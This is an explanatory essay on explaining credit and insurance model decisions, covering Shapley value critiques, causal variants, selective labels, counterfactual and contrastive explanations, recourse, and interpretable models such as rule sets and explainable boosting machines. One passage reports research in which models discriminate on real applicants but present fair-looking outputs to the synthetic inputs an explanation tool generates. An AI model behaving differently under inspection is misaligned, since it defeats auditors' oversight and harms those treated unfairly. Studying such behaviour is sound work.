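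Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to find the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the ranking result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

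In an invented example of the first problem, a lender rejects anyone who has missed a payment or has high card use. One applicant has low card use but has missed a payment, which guarantees rejection whatever their card use. The output is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. If all four combinations of payment history and card use are equally common, the average output is 0.75.

| Order | Missed payment | Low card use |
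|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | +0.25 | 0 |
| Low card use first | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| **Shapley value** | **+0.375** | **−0.125** |

A defender of SHAP can reply, as Janzing and colleagues do to a related complaint, that these figures explain a departure from the average. Low card use does make rejection less likely for someone whose payment record is unknown, and the −0.125 reflects that. The related complaint is that two features can receive different contributions even when they have the same value and the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, because a value further from its own average does more to move the output away from the average output.

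The reply shows that the calculation is coherent, but it is less convincing as a defence of the chart. A loan officer who sees a favourable bar for card use may suppose that card use affected the decision, when no level of card use could have prevented this rejection. Zero contributions are a worse problem, because a feature can raise the output in some combinations and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel and the chart omits a feature that helps guarantee the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to coalitions that make sense for players in a game but, in its view, should not count when explaining a model.

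### From the score to the decision

Suppose a lender lowers its cut-off from a 25% risk of default to 20%. An applicant with a 22% risk would have been approved before the change but is rejected after it. The feature contributions are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different decisions.

A policy rule can decide an application regardless of the score. Another applicant has an estimated risk of 12%, but the loan would take total borrowing to 85% of the home's value, and the lender's limit is 80%. If the overlay still displays a chart, its largest unfavourable bar might be card use, which had nothing to do with the rejection. In claims handling, people make the decision after the model scores the claim. If an investigator phones the garage and then refuses to pay because the repair never took place, the 23 days explain only why the investigator had the file. An institution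 that wants to record the causes of its decisions has to log the cut-off in force, the rules that were triggered and the reviewer's own reasons alongside the contributions.

Part of the decision may also lie upstream, in a score that another company calculated. The two-line rule in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial illustrates this. It classes an applicant as Bad in either of these cases:

- ExternalRiskEstimate is 75 or less, and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts.
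- ExternalRiskEstimate is 72 or less, and the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

Applicant 1272 meets the first condition, with 17 satisfactory accounts and an estimate of 65. The rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why the estimate is 65, and the dataset doesn't break the estimate down.

A late payment can lower ExternalRiskEstimate and also appear in its own field. Marginal sampling changes the late-payment field without recalculating ExternalRiskEstimate, so the late-payment bar leaves out any effect the payment has through ExternalRiskEstimate. If the bureau recorded the payment by mistake, correcting only that field would understate the effect of the error. The lender would need a new ExternalRiskEstimate from FICO to work out what the applicant's score should have been.

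### When low income leads to debt

Features can influence each other in the same way without a second company. An invented model estimates default risk in points. It receives income and the debt-to-income ratio, but ignores income and adds 2 points for every percentage point the ratio is above average. Among borrowers, each $1,000 of income below the average goes with a ratio 0.5 percentage points higher. One applicant earns $20,000 less than average and has a ratio 15 percentage points above average, so the score is 30 points above average.

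Marginal sampling gives all 30 points to debt. But this applicant's low income may be a reason for the debt, and Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want the explanation to reflect that. They define the value of a coalition as

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

The notation is the one that Janzing and colleagues use, but here the intervention is on the applicant's real circumstances, so other features can respond to it. If low income leads to debt, the calculation runs as follows:

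1. **Income first.** Setting income $20,000 below average raises the expected debt ratio by 10 points and the score by 20. Revealing the actual debt ratio, 15 points above average, adds the other 10.
2. **Debt first.** Setting the debt ratio adds all 30 points. Income then adds nothing, because the model ignores it.
3. **Average.** Income gets 10 points and debt gets 20.

The 10 points for income are an indirect effect, because income affects the score only through debt. Heskes and colleagues' method separates direct from indirect effects, so an overlay could label each kind.

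*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) instead uses conditional sampling and only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the example, only the order with income first remains, which gives 20 points to income and 10 to debt. This method drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three.

| Method | What the user must supply | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
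| Marginal Shapley values | A reference population | 0 | 30 |
| Causal Shapley values | Also a causal order, and whether features on the same level share a hidden cause | 10 | 20 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Also a causal order | 20 | 10 |

The figures depend on the assumption that low income leads to debt. Suppose instead that illness reduces people's income and also drives them into debt. The data on income and debt could be identical, but changing someone's income would no longer affect their debt, and the causal Shapley values would be 0 for income and 30 for debt. Conditional sampling gives the same values in both situations. If the user puts income and debt on the same level, asymmetric Shapley values give income 10 points whether the two affect each other or share a hidden cause.

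Neither method requires a complete causal graph of a credit file, which nobody has. The user can instead sort features into groups and put the groups in causal order, for instance age, then income, then debts. For Heskes and colleagues' method, the user also specifies whether the features within each group affect one another or share an unrecorded common cause. The open-source R and Python package *shapr* (2025) accepts this information and calculates both kinds of value. Credit features are still hard to order because debts can cause late payments and late fees can add to debts. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel out the benefits of their approach, and advise having an expert in the field verify those assumptions.

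Asymmetric values can also change when a user declares that one feature precedes another, even if neither has a causal effect on the other. Heskes and colleagues take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, both Shapley values are ¼. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, while the causal values stay at ¼. Causal values are therefore safer for a lender unsure of its causal order. Asymmetric and causal values both take longer to calculate than marginal values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal variants out of their fraud study because the models and assumptions they need often don't suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

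None of this shows what causes default. Heskes and colleagues describe a causal Shapley value as an estimate of a feature's total effect on the target, but the only outcome in their formula is $f$, the model's output. Suppose illness causes both debt and default. If a relative pays off the applicant's excess debt, the score falls by 30 points, but the illness remains, and perhaps much of the risk does too.

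### Traits that the model never receives

The 23 HELOC inputs do not include race, sex or age, so a contribution chart cannot show them. They may still affect the model's output through correlated inputs, known as proxies. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders deny credit to whole neighbourhoods and can exclude a racial group without using race.

An auditor who has the trait on file could add it to the explanation. Like the unused default flag, it can then receive credit only under conditional sampling, and the amount depends on what else is on the list. Suppose that a neighbourhood code matches a protected group exactly. Revealing card use alone raises the expected score by 10 points, revealing the neighbourhood alone raises it by 20, and revealing both raises it by 60. Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a redundant feature then give:

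| Features in the audit | Card use | Neighbourhood | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use and neighbourhood | 25 | 35 | Not listed |
| All three | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Both rows use the same model and applicant. In the first row, the neighbourhood matters more than card use, and in the second it matters half as much. An auditor could choose either list in good faith.

A trait can look unimportant even when it is an input. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other inputs in the calculation, sex had the largest value, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Its value rose because much of its influence passes through marital status, occupation and working hours.

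Whether such influence is unfair depends on its route, which reversing the order of the features can help to show. Frye and colleagues invented two sets of college admissions data. In both, women applied more often to the more competitive department, and in one, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. Admission rates were similar, at 62% for men and 38% for women in one set and 64% and 36% in the other. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two sets. When the calculation revealed department before gender, the value for gender was close to zero in the set without referrals and clearly above zero in the set with them. A lender could put income first in the same way, but someone must first decide that income is an acceptable route, which an explanation method can't determine.

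An institution could also hide discrimination on purpose. Slack and colleagues, as described by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate when scoring realistic applicants but behave differently on the artificial combinations of feature values that KernelSHAP generates, so the contributions look fair. Fair-looking contributions are therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. Comparing approval rates and errors between groups is a more direct test.

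### What the training data recorded

A model that predicts default learns which features accompany default in past records. In the tutorial's weighted model, the odds of good repayment are about 2.2 times as high for a borrower whose last credit request was at least a month ago as for one with a more recent request, other things being equal. But waiting a month doesn't make anyone more able to repay. The recent request may be a sign of financial trouble, or the borrower may just have been looking for a loan.

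The records are also incomplete, since lenders don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and insurers have findings only for claims that somebody investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

This can distort an explanation. For example, a hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from people with a missed payment. Of these applicants, 200 have substantial savings and a 5% risk of default, and 800 have little saved and a 20% risk. Loan officers ask about savings and approve only the 200 with substantial savings. Applicants without a missed payment also have a 5% risk.

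The lender then trains a model on its approved loans, without a field for savings. Because of the loan officers' earlier caution, people with and without a missed payment default equally often among those loans, so the model learns to ignore missed payments. SHAP correctly gives them a contribution of zero, and the explanation could pass any test of fidelity. But across all 1,000 applicants with a missed payment, the risk is 17%. If the lender relies on the model and approves the other 800, it should expect 160 defaults, while the model predicts 40.

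In fraud detection, the choice of which claims to investigate can create a contribution where there should be none. Suppose that 10% of claims are fraudulent, regardless of how soon after the start of the policy the accident happens. Investigators distrust early accidents, so they examine a random half of those claims and only 5% of the others. The insurer records every uninvestigated claim as honest.

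| | Claims | Fraudulent | Investigated | Confirmed fraud | Recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early accident | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 5% |
| Later accident | 9,000 | 900 | 450 | 45 | 0.5% |

A model trained on these records learns to treat early accidents as ten times as risky. Its chart will show a large positive contribution for the 23 days, which accurately describes the model but reflects where investigators looked. If the insurer now uses the model's scores to choose which claims to refer, it will investigate even more early accidents, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the pattern.

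Using only investigated claims would fix this example, because the investigators chose claims at random within each group and found fraud in 10% of both groups. Real investigators, however, follow tips and hunches. Suppose they had investigated later accidents only after a tip-off, and 40% of those claims had proved fraudulent. Early accidents would then appear to have a quarter of the fraud rate of later ones, and the same 23 days could receive a negative contribution.

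The remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. An insurer can investigate a small random sample of the claims its model would pay automatically, and a lender can approve a few applicants just beyond its cut-off and accept some extra losses. Until they do, an analyst who sees a large contribution from an early accident can at least ask the model's developers how many later accidents the insurer investigated.

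## Does an explanation show what would have changed the decision?

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval, and an analyst may want to know whether a doubtful entry in the file made any difference. The longest bar on a contribution chart may answer neither question. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a small example that can be retold as a motor claim. A fraud score adds 1 point for an early accident and 1 point for a late report. If the repair estimate is large, it adds another 10 points for each of those two. The insurer refers every claim with at least 1 point. A claim with all three features scores 22:

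| Feature | Contribution | Score without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large repair estimate | 10 | 2 | Refer |
| Early accident | 6 | 11 | Refer |
| Late report | 6 | 11 | Refer |

The estimate makes the largest contribution but does not affect the decision. It adds to the score only when there is an early accident or a late report, and either of those is already enough to reach the cut-off. The insurer would have paid automatically only if the accident had been later and the report prompt.

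Software can instead calculate contributions to the decision, counting a referral as 1 and a payment as 0. The estimate then correctly gets zero, and the other two features get 0.5 each. But a rule that refers only claims with both an early accident and a late report produces the same three numbers, and under that rule changing either feature is enough to reverse the decision. In another example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, changing only a feature with a contribution of zero can reverse the decision.

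### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Most methods for finding a counterfactual explanation look for the changed version of a case that is closest to the real one and would have received a different decision:

$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_j\frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{m_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{approve}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is the changed record, $f$ is the decision and $m_j$ puts the features on a common scale. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that, for $m_j$, researchers have mostly settled on the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between people's values and the median.

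Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features instead. Replacing all of them with reference values must change the decision, and replacing only some of them must not. Take the earlier applicant with a score of 70, which would be 30 without the high card use, 20 without the missed payment and 10 without either. Unlike the contributions, the counterfactual explanations depend on the cut-off:

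| Lender rejects scores above | What would have led to approval |
|---|---|
| 30 | Lower card use, or no missed payment |
| 25 | No missed payment |
| 15 | Lower card use and no missed payment |

The same thing happened when Fernández-Loría and colleagues used real LendingClub loans to simulate a lender that rejects anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. For one applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both. SHAP, applied to the decision and restricted to these two features, gave each feature a value of 0.5 at both cut-offs.

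A decision can have many counterfactual explanations. For two of the LendingClub applicants, SHAP ranked the same features highest, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, with only one in common. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types and finds that a particular decision may have no explanation of the concise types, but can have a very large number of the types that always exist.

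### The Contrastive Explanations Method

AI Explainability 360 gives the bank customer an explanation from the Contrastive Explanations Method, which Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, developed at IBM and the University of Michigan. It looks for two things:

- **Pertinent negatives** are features whose absence is necessary for the classification, so that adding them would change it.
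- **Pertinent positives** are a minimal set of features, already present, that would produce the same classification by themselves.

In one medical example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The three symptoms are pertinent positives for flu. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because their presence would point to pneumonia.

To find a pertinent negative for a rejected applicant, the method looks for a set of changes $\delta$ that minimises

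$$c\,\max\{z_{\text{Bad}}-z_{\text{Good}},\,-\kappa\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{Bad}}$ and $z_{\text{Good}}$ are the network's two outputs for the changed record $x+\delta$. The first term rewards changes until "Good" leads by $\kappa$. The next two keep the changes few and small. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce ordinary records, which tends to reproduce strange ones badly. A developer without an autoencoder sets $\gamma$ to zero and loses that check.

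Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts at a large corporation to review explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations. The gap between the pertinent positives and LIME amounts to fewer than two of the 45 invoices. The experts judged whether each explanation suited the network's classification, so the result doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone find a misclassified invoice.

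### What would have approved applicant 1272?

In AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial, the method changes three of applicant 1272's 23 features, and the network then classes the applicant as Good:

| Feature | Actual | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ExternalRiskEstimate (FICO's summary) | 65 | 80.84 |
| Average age of accounts, months | 52 | 65.62 |
| Accounts in good standing | 17 | 21.4 |

Smaller changes would also work. The tutorial requires "Good" to lead by at least 0.2, but here it leads by 0.41, and the estimated probability of "Bad" falls from 0.69 to 0.40, below the 0.5 cut-off. If the network's output changes roughly evenly as the inputs change, about two-thirds of each change would have been enough, which would raise FICO's summary to about 75.5. An applicant who treated 81 as the target could wait longer than necessary.

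The applicant could raise FICO's summary by 16 points only by improving something else in the credit record, such as card balances. But the changed profile keeps card use at 57% and leaves every other debt unchanged.

If the applicant opens and closes no accounts, the average account age rises by one month every month, so the second change takes about 14 months. By then the oldest account would be 270 months old instead of 256, and the five recent requests for credit would all be more than six months old. The profile leaves both fields unchanged. An applicant who waited would therefore have a different record from the one the network approved, probably a safer one, and might qualify sooner.

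The third change means 22 accounts in good standing, since 21.4 must be rounded up, but the profile still lists only 19 accounts in total. This may not be a contradiction, because two real records in the same tutorial also have more accounts in good standing than in total (61 against 37 and 18 against 11). Evidently the two fields don't count the same accounts, or one of them contains errors. If they do count the same accounts, the applicant needs at least three new ones. Opening them would lower the average age from 52 months to about 45, and reaching an average of 65.62 would then take almost 21 months instead of 14. The tutorial ran the method without an autoencoder, and nothing else in the search checks for conflicts between fields.

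### Why the method never suggests paying off debt

All three changes are increases. The tutorial says the method changes features by a "minimal (positive) amount", which matches Dhurandhar and colleagues' paper, where the search for pertinent negatives allows only additions. This restriction makes sense for images of handwritten digits, where adding means drawing on a blank background. In a credit record, it excludes any improvement made by lowering a number.

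According to the HELOC data dictionary, risk rises with six of the 23 features: card balance as a share of limits, balance on fixed-payment loans, number of cards close to their limit, accounts opened in the past year, and two counts of recent requests for credit. These include most of what a borrower could change within a year, but the method can't recommend any of those changes. Applicant 1272 could pay down the cards or stop applying for credit for six months, but this explanation doesn't show whether either would have been enough.

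A developer can work around the restriction by reversing the scale of those six features before training, for instance by giving the network the unused share of the card limit. Advice to reduce debt then corresponds to an increase in the feature's value.

The tutorial's pertinent positive has a similar problem. According to the tutorial, applicant 9 would still have been approved even if only three features had kept their values: FICO's summary, the number of accounts in good standing and the percentage never paid late. A fourth, the average age of accounts, could fall from 65 months to 4. Most of the other features become zero, so the tutorial treats them as unimportant. But zero is the safest value for card use, so the network was evaluating a profile with no card debt instead of the applicant's actual card use of 12%. The profile also contradicts itself, because it has 61 accounts in good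 standing but a total of zero accounts.

### Actions and their consequences

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing something about their situation. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe an action as

$$x'=x+v+z(v)$$

where $v$ is the change the person makes to one feature and $z(v)$ is what happens to the others as a result. If applicant 1272 waits 14 months, $v$ is the extra account age, and $z(v)$ includes the older oldest account and the expired requests. The contrastive method leaves out $z(v)$.

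Cheon and colleagues have experts write down constraints on how features can change. For example, people can't choose to change their age, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and a borrower whose account history gets longer must also get older. The software then tries the permitted changes to each feature and calculates its responsiveness, the share of those changes that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been rejected. Repaying one loan or all three would lead to approval, but repaying two would not, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of ⅔. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature has a responsiveness of 1, while age has a responsiveness of 0.

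Cheon and colleagues compared this with SHAP for a person whom a tree-based model had refused credit. The four features with the largest SHAP values included age and card use. No change to any one of those four could have led to approval, but a change to either monthly income or having multiple credit lines could have. They call a list like the SHAP one "reasons without recourse".

Responsiveness treats every permitted change as equally likely, so a raise of $50 counts as much as one of $50,000. It is not the probability that a real person will succeed. It also considers only one feature at a time. If every feature has a responsiveness of zero, approval may require several changes together, as it might for applicant 1272, or it may be impossible. Cheon and colleagues illustrate the impossible case with a model that rejects everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. They suggest that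 in such cases the lender withhold the usual explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator.

Even a feasible action may improve the score without making the borrower more likely to repay. Someone who borrowed from a relative to clear a credit card would lower the card-use field but still owe just as much. Opening three unnecessary accounts might eventually improve applicant 1272's score in the same way. AI Explainability 360 suggests that banks collect pertinent negatives from many rejected applicants to find features that people could manipulate. To find out whether its advice reduces defaults, a lender would need to know what causes default, or test the advice on borrowers and track their repayments.

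### The hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few features. Other researchers have proposed remedies for some of the problems, and the table adds the obvious ones for the rest:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to an action | A better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment | Include the action's effects on other features |
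| The data show how changes compare in size | A year in the job equals $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's | Ask applicants what each change would cost them |
| Only this decision matters | Staying in a job to qualify may mean giving up one with better health insurance | Offer several options |
| The model is stable, consistent in direction and answers yes or no | The lender retrains it, or approves people with two to four years in a job but not five, or offers only a high interest rate | Honour the original explanation, constrain the model, and let applicants choose a target rate |

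The second assumption also affects applicant 1272. The tutorial scales each feature by its range in the data, and one record has an average account age of 383 months, so waiting 14 months counts as a change of less than 4%.

The counterfactual library DiCE returns several options, so applicants can use what they know about their own lives to choose between them. This is probably the most practical of these remedies, but it works only if the options are possible. Methods that account for an action's consequences are better at ensuring that they are, but these methods depend on someone describing those consequences correctly. Nobody can do that for a whole credit file, but a few simple constraints, such as requiring whole numbers of accounts, would have improved applicant 1272's explanation.

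Barocas and colleagues argue that some tensions will remain. To tailor advice to an applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, which few people want to share. Offering more options reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Whoever selects the options also has power over the applicant. For example, a lender could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most interest and leave out a slower way to qualify for a cheaper one.

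An explanation can also mislead by listing only what applicants can change. If a decision depended mainly on a fixed characteristic, such a list would hide that fact, which the applicant may need to know to contest the decision.

### What an analyst can use a counterfactual for

An analyst is judging the case as it stands, so a change that would be useless as advice can still be informative. Suppose the investigator of the motor claim learns from the insurer's phone log that the driver reported the accident after two days, not nine. Rerunning the model with the correct figure shows whether the claim would still have scored above 0.60. A bar of +0.17 for the late report can't show this, because it is an average over many combinations of features. The Feedzai overlay described earlier doesn't let analysts change the data, but adding this would take little extra work, since the model already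 scores new cases all day.

A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give the example of an applicant refused a $70,000 loan who would still have been refused $10,000. A loan officer who sees this can stop negotiating over the amount and look at the rest of the file. Their method also identifies another feature that keeps the decision the same, such as a poor credit score, and people in their user study preferred explanations that included it.

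Pertinent negatives can direct an analyst to facts worth checking. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' invoice study, the network rated one invoice medium risk. The vendor was registered with the company, but the goods were a risky type. The pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from the lists of forbidden parties. An analyst could then check that the company had searched the current lists under the vendor's correct name.

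As with contributions, the answer depends on what the applicant is compared with. One of the LendingClub applicants asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than the average loan, and would have been approved for an average amount. But approved applicants with similar records had asked for almost as much. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the applicant with them, the only explanation left was an income about $32,600 lower than expected. They suggest that comparison with the average may be adequate for a manager who wants to understand a rejection, but that an applicant needs the comparison with similar people. A loan officer considering an override probably needs that comparison too, because it shows what is unusual about the applicant.

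A counterfactual can't show whether a rejection was a mistake, because sound rejections have counterfactuals too. If a very small change would have reversed the decision, that means only that the case lies close to the cut-off. That is a good reason to spend more time on the file, since a minor error in the data could have decided the outcome.

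## Would a model that can be read directly be better?

Many of the difficulties so far come from describing a complicated model from the outside. A lender could avoid them by choosing a model simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for models too complicated to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret.

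### Rudin's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. On data with meaningful features, complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones.
2. No explanation can match a black box everywhere. If one did, the institution could use the explanation and throw away the black box.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to make sense of the model.
4. Reviewers who know something that isn't in the database can't tell how far to adjust a black box's score for it.
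5. A black box with an explanation attached makes for a complicated procedure, in which people make mistakes.

The claim that explanations can't match the model is most convincing for methods that fit a second model, such as LIME. Rudin points out that if the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. However, a statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. "Without the missed payment, this applicant's score would be 20 instead of 70" may be accurate, although it covers only one applicant. The stronger complaint against contributions is that they leave too much out. For example, the earlier bars of 25 and 35 didn't show an interaction.

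Rudin illustrates the problem of outside information with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who don't know this may fail to allow for it. Publishing the list of inputs would solve that problem for any type of model. But a loan officer who learns that an applicant has large savings also needs to know how much those savings should lower the risk, and reading the model won't show this if it has no field for savings.

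Clerks are more likely to make a mistake on a form when a model needs more inputs. COMPAS requires more than 130. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. The share would be 21% for the 23 HELOC features and 2% for a rule with two features. This favours models with few inputs, which are usually also the readable ones.

Lenders and insurers may object that people can manipulate a model they understand. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be safe to publish, because the way to improve it is to become more creditworthy. This argument works better for credit than for fraud. If an insurer revealed that it treats accidents in the first month of a policy as suspicious, a dishonest driver could wait until the second month to make the same false claim.

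### How much accuracy does a lender give up?

AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial and Davis and colleagues both compared readable models with neural networks on the HELOC data. They prepared the data differently, so the figures are comparable only within each group:

| Comparison | Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Two-clause rule | 69.7% |
| Tutorial | Logistic rule model | 72.6% |
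| Tutorial | Small neural network | 72.2% |
| Davis and colleagues | One rule, using only FICO's summary | 70.7% |
| Davis and colleagues | Two-layer additive model | 74.1% |
| Davis and colleagues | Best neural network | 74.75% |

The tutorial's logistic rule model effectively tied with the neural network, leading by the equivalent of nine borrowers in a test set of 2,468. Davis and colleagues' neural network led by 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either model's figure (about 0.9 points), although they present it as the winner. The additive model wrongly approved slightly fewer of the bad borrowers (21.8% against 22.4%) and wrongly rejected slightly more of the good ones.

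Davis and colleagues reply that small gains are worth a lot of money in a market as large as US mortgages, and point out that their network beats the single rule by four points. But the additive model already beats that rule by 3.4 points.

The HELOC data may favor readable models, though. Rudin and colleagues introduced the two-layer additive model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They note that each of the 23 HELOC features is meaningful by itself, so an algorithm doesn't have to construct better ones. One of the features is already a credit score. Davis and colleagues expect complex models to gain more from the larger datasets that lenders hold, but they didn't test this. On Pratama and Tseng's larger set of loans, the combined model was more accurate than logistic regression, though a more flexible readable model might have been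 as accurate.

Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set, and argues that a large set probably includes a model simple enough to read directly. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee success. A lender's readable model may also be one of many, and an equally accurate alternative might reject the same applicant for different reasons.

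Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, since it would reveal any accuracy each lender would lose by using a readable model.

### The two-clause rule

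The tutorial's simplest model is the earlier two-clause rule, which uses only ExternalRiskEstimate and the number of satisfactory accounts. Simplified, the rule classifies as Bad anyone with an estimate of 72 or less, and anyone with an estimate of 73 to 75 and at most 17 satisfactory accounts. A reader can see without running a counterfactual search that applicant 1272, who has an estimate of 65 and 17 satisfactory accounts, would need an estimate of 76, or 73 with one more account, to avoid being classified as Bad.

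The rule comes from Boolean Rule Column Generation (BRCG), a method that Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, developed at IBM. The software first turns each numerical feature into yes-or-no conditions. For ExternalRiskEstimate it tries nine thresholds, including 72 and 75, which divide the training data into ten roughly equal groups. It couldn't have chosen 73 or 74. It then looks for the set of clauses that minimises

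$$\sum_{i\in \text{Bad}}\xi_i+\sum_{i\in \text{Good}}\;\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k c_k w_k\le C$$

Here $w_k$ is 1 if the rule includes clause $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_i$ contains the clauses that borrower $i$ meets. For a Bad borrower, $\xi_i$ is 1 if none of the chosen clauses applies. The total therefore rises by one for each Bad borrower the rule misses, and by one each time a chosen clause wrongly catches a Good borrower. A clause's complexity $c_k$ is one plus its number of conditions, and $C$ limits the chosen clauses' total complexity.

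There are far too many possible clauses to list, so column generation builds up the list gradually:

1. Start with a few clauses and solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractional values of $w_k$.
2. Use the solution to search for a missing clause that would lower the total.
3. Add it and solve again, until no such clause remains.
4. Choose whole clauses from the resulting list.

If the search runs to completion, it also gives a limit on how much better any other rule could do on the training data. AI Explainability 360 includes only a faster version, which uses a shortcut to search for clauses and penalises complexity instead of capping it. With the tutorial's settings, an extra clause with two conditions must reduce the error by more than 0.3 percentage points to be worth including. According to the tutorial, the full method finds slightly longer rules with an accuracy of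 nearly 72%.

### Reading an additive model's curves

The logistic rule model adds 36 terms to get the log-odds of good repayment. Some terms are conditions, such as "average account age is 52 months or less", and others are ordinary numerical features. The software generates candidate conditions by column generation, fits a logistic regression to them, and penalises extra terms.

All the conditions in this model involve a single feature, so the 36 terms combine into 14 curves, one per feature. To read a curve, compare its height at two values. The difference is the change in log-odds when that feature changes and the others stay the same. For average account age, the conditions add up as follows:

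| Average age of accounts | Amount added to log-odds of good repayment |
|---|---|
| 52 months or less | −0.77 |
| 53 to 61 months | −0.33 |
| 62 to 76 months | −0.25 |
| 77 to 84 months | −0.18 |
| More than 84 months | 0 |

(The model also includes a gentle upward slope, which makes little difference from one month to the next.)

Applicant 1272's accounts have an average age of exactly 52 months. At 53 months, the log-odds of good repayment would be 0.43 higher, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. No borrower becomes that much safer in a month, and the jump occurs only because 52 is one of the thresholds the software was allowed to use. A lending expert could see the jump in the model's curve and ask the developer to smooth it, whereas a contribution chart would show only a bar for account age.

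Each curve shows what a feature adds when the model already has the others. The late-payment curves therefore leave out any effect that late payments have through FICO's summary, as does the late-payment bar discussed earlier.

### Explainable boosting machines and insurance tariffs

The explainable boosting machine, the best-known model in the InterpretML toolkit, is another additive model. It starts with flat curves and takes the features in turn. For each feature, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. After many rounds, the curves can take almost any shape. The model can also include a few pairs of features:

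$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve and each $f_{jk}$ is a two-way table, which developers often display as a heat map. In the earlier example where high card use and a missed payment together added 30 extra points, a table for the pair could show those points separately. The curves can be jagged where there are few borrowers, and if two features are closely related, the model may divide the effect between them arbitrarily.

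Insurers have long used readable models to set prices. A generalised linear model with a logarithmic scale gives a multiplier for each characteristic. In the earlier motor example, the model multiplies $400 by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for an urban address, and an underwriter can check the resulting $720 premium with a calculator. Insurers often fit one model for how often drivers claim and another for the average cost of a claim, then multiply the results.

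The drawback is that an actuary has to specify the shape of each effect and any interactions. If young drivers in cities cost 10% more than the two multipliers imply, the correct premium is $792, but the model will keep giving $720 until someone adds a term for the combination. An insurer could use an explainable boosting machine to find such pairs and add the important ones to its existing tariff.

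### The FICO challenge

According to Rudin, FICO told entrants in its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge to build a black box and then explain it. Two of the prizes went to readable models instead. A two-layer additive model earned the FICO recognition award, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) develops it further. The model sorts the features into groups, calculates a score for each group, and combines these into an overall score.

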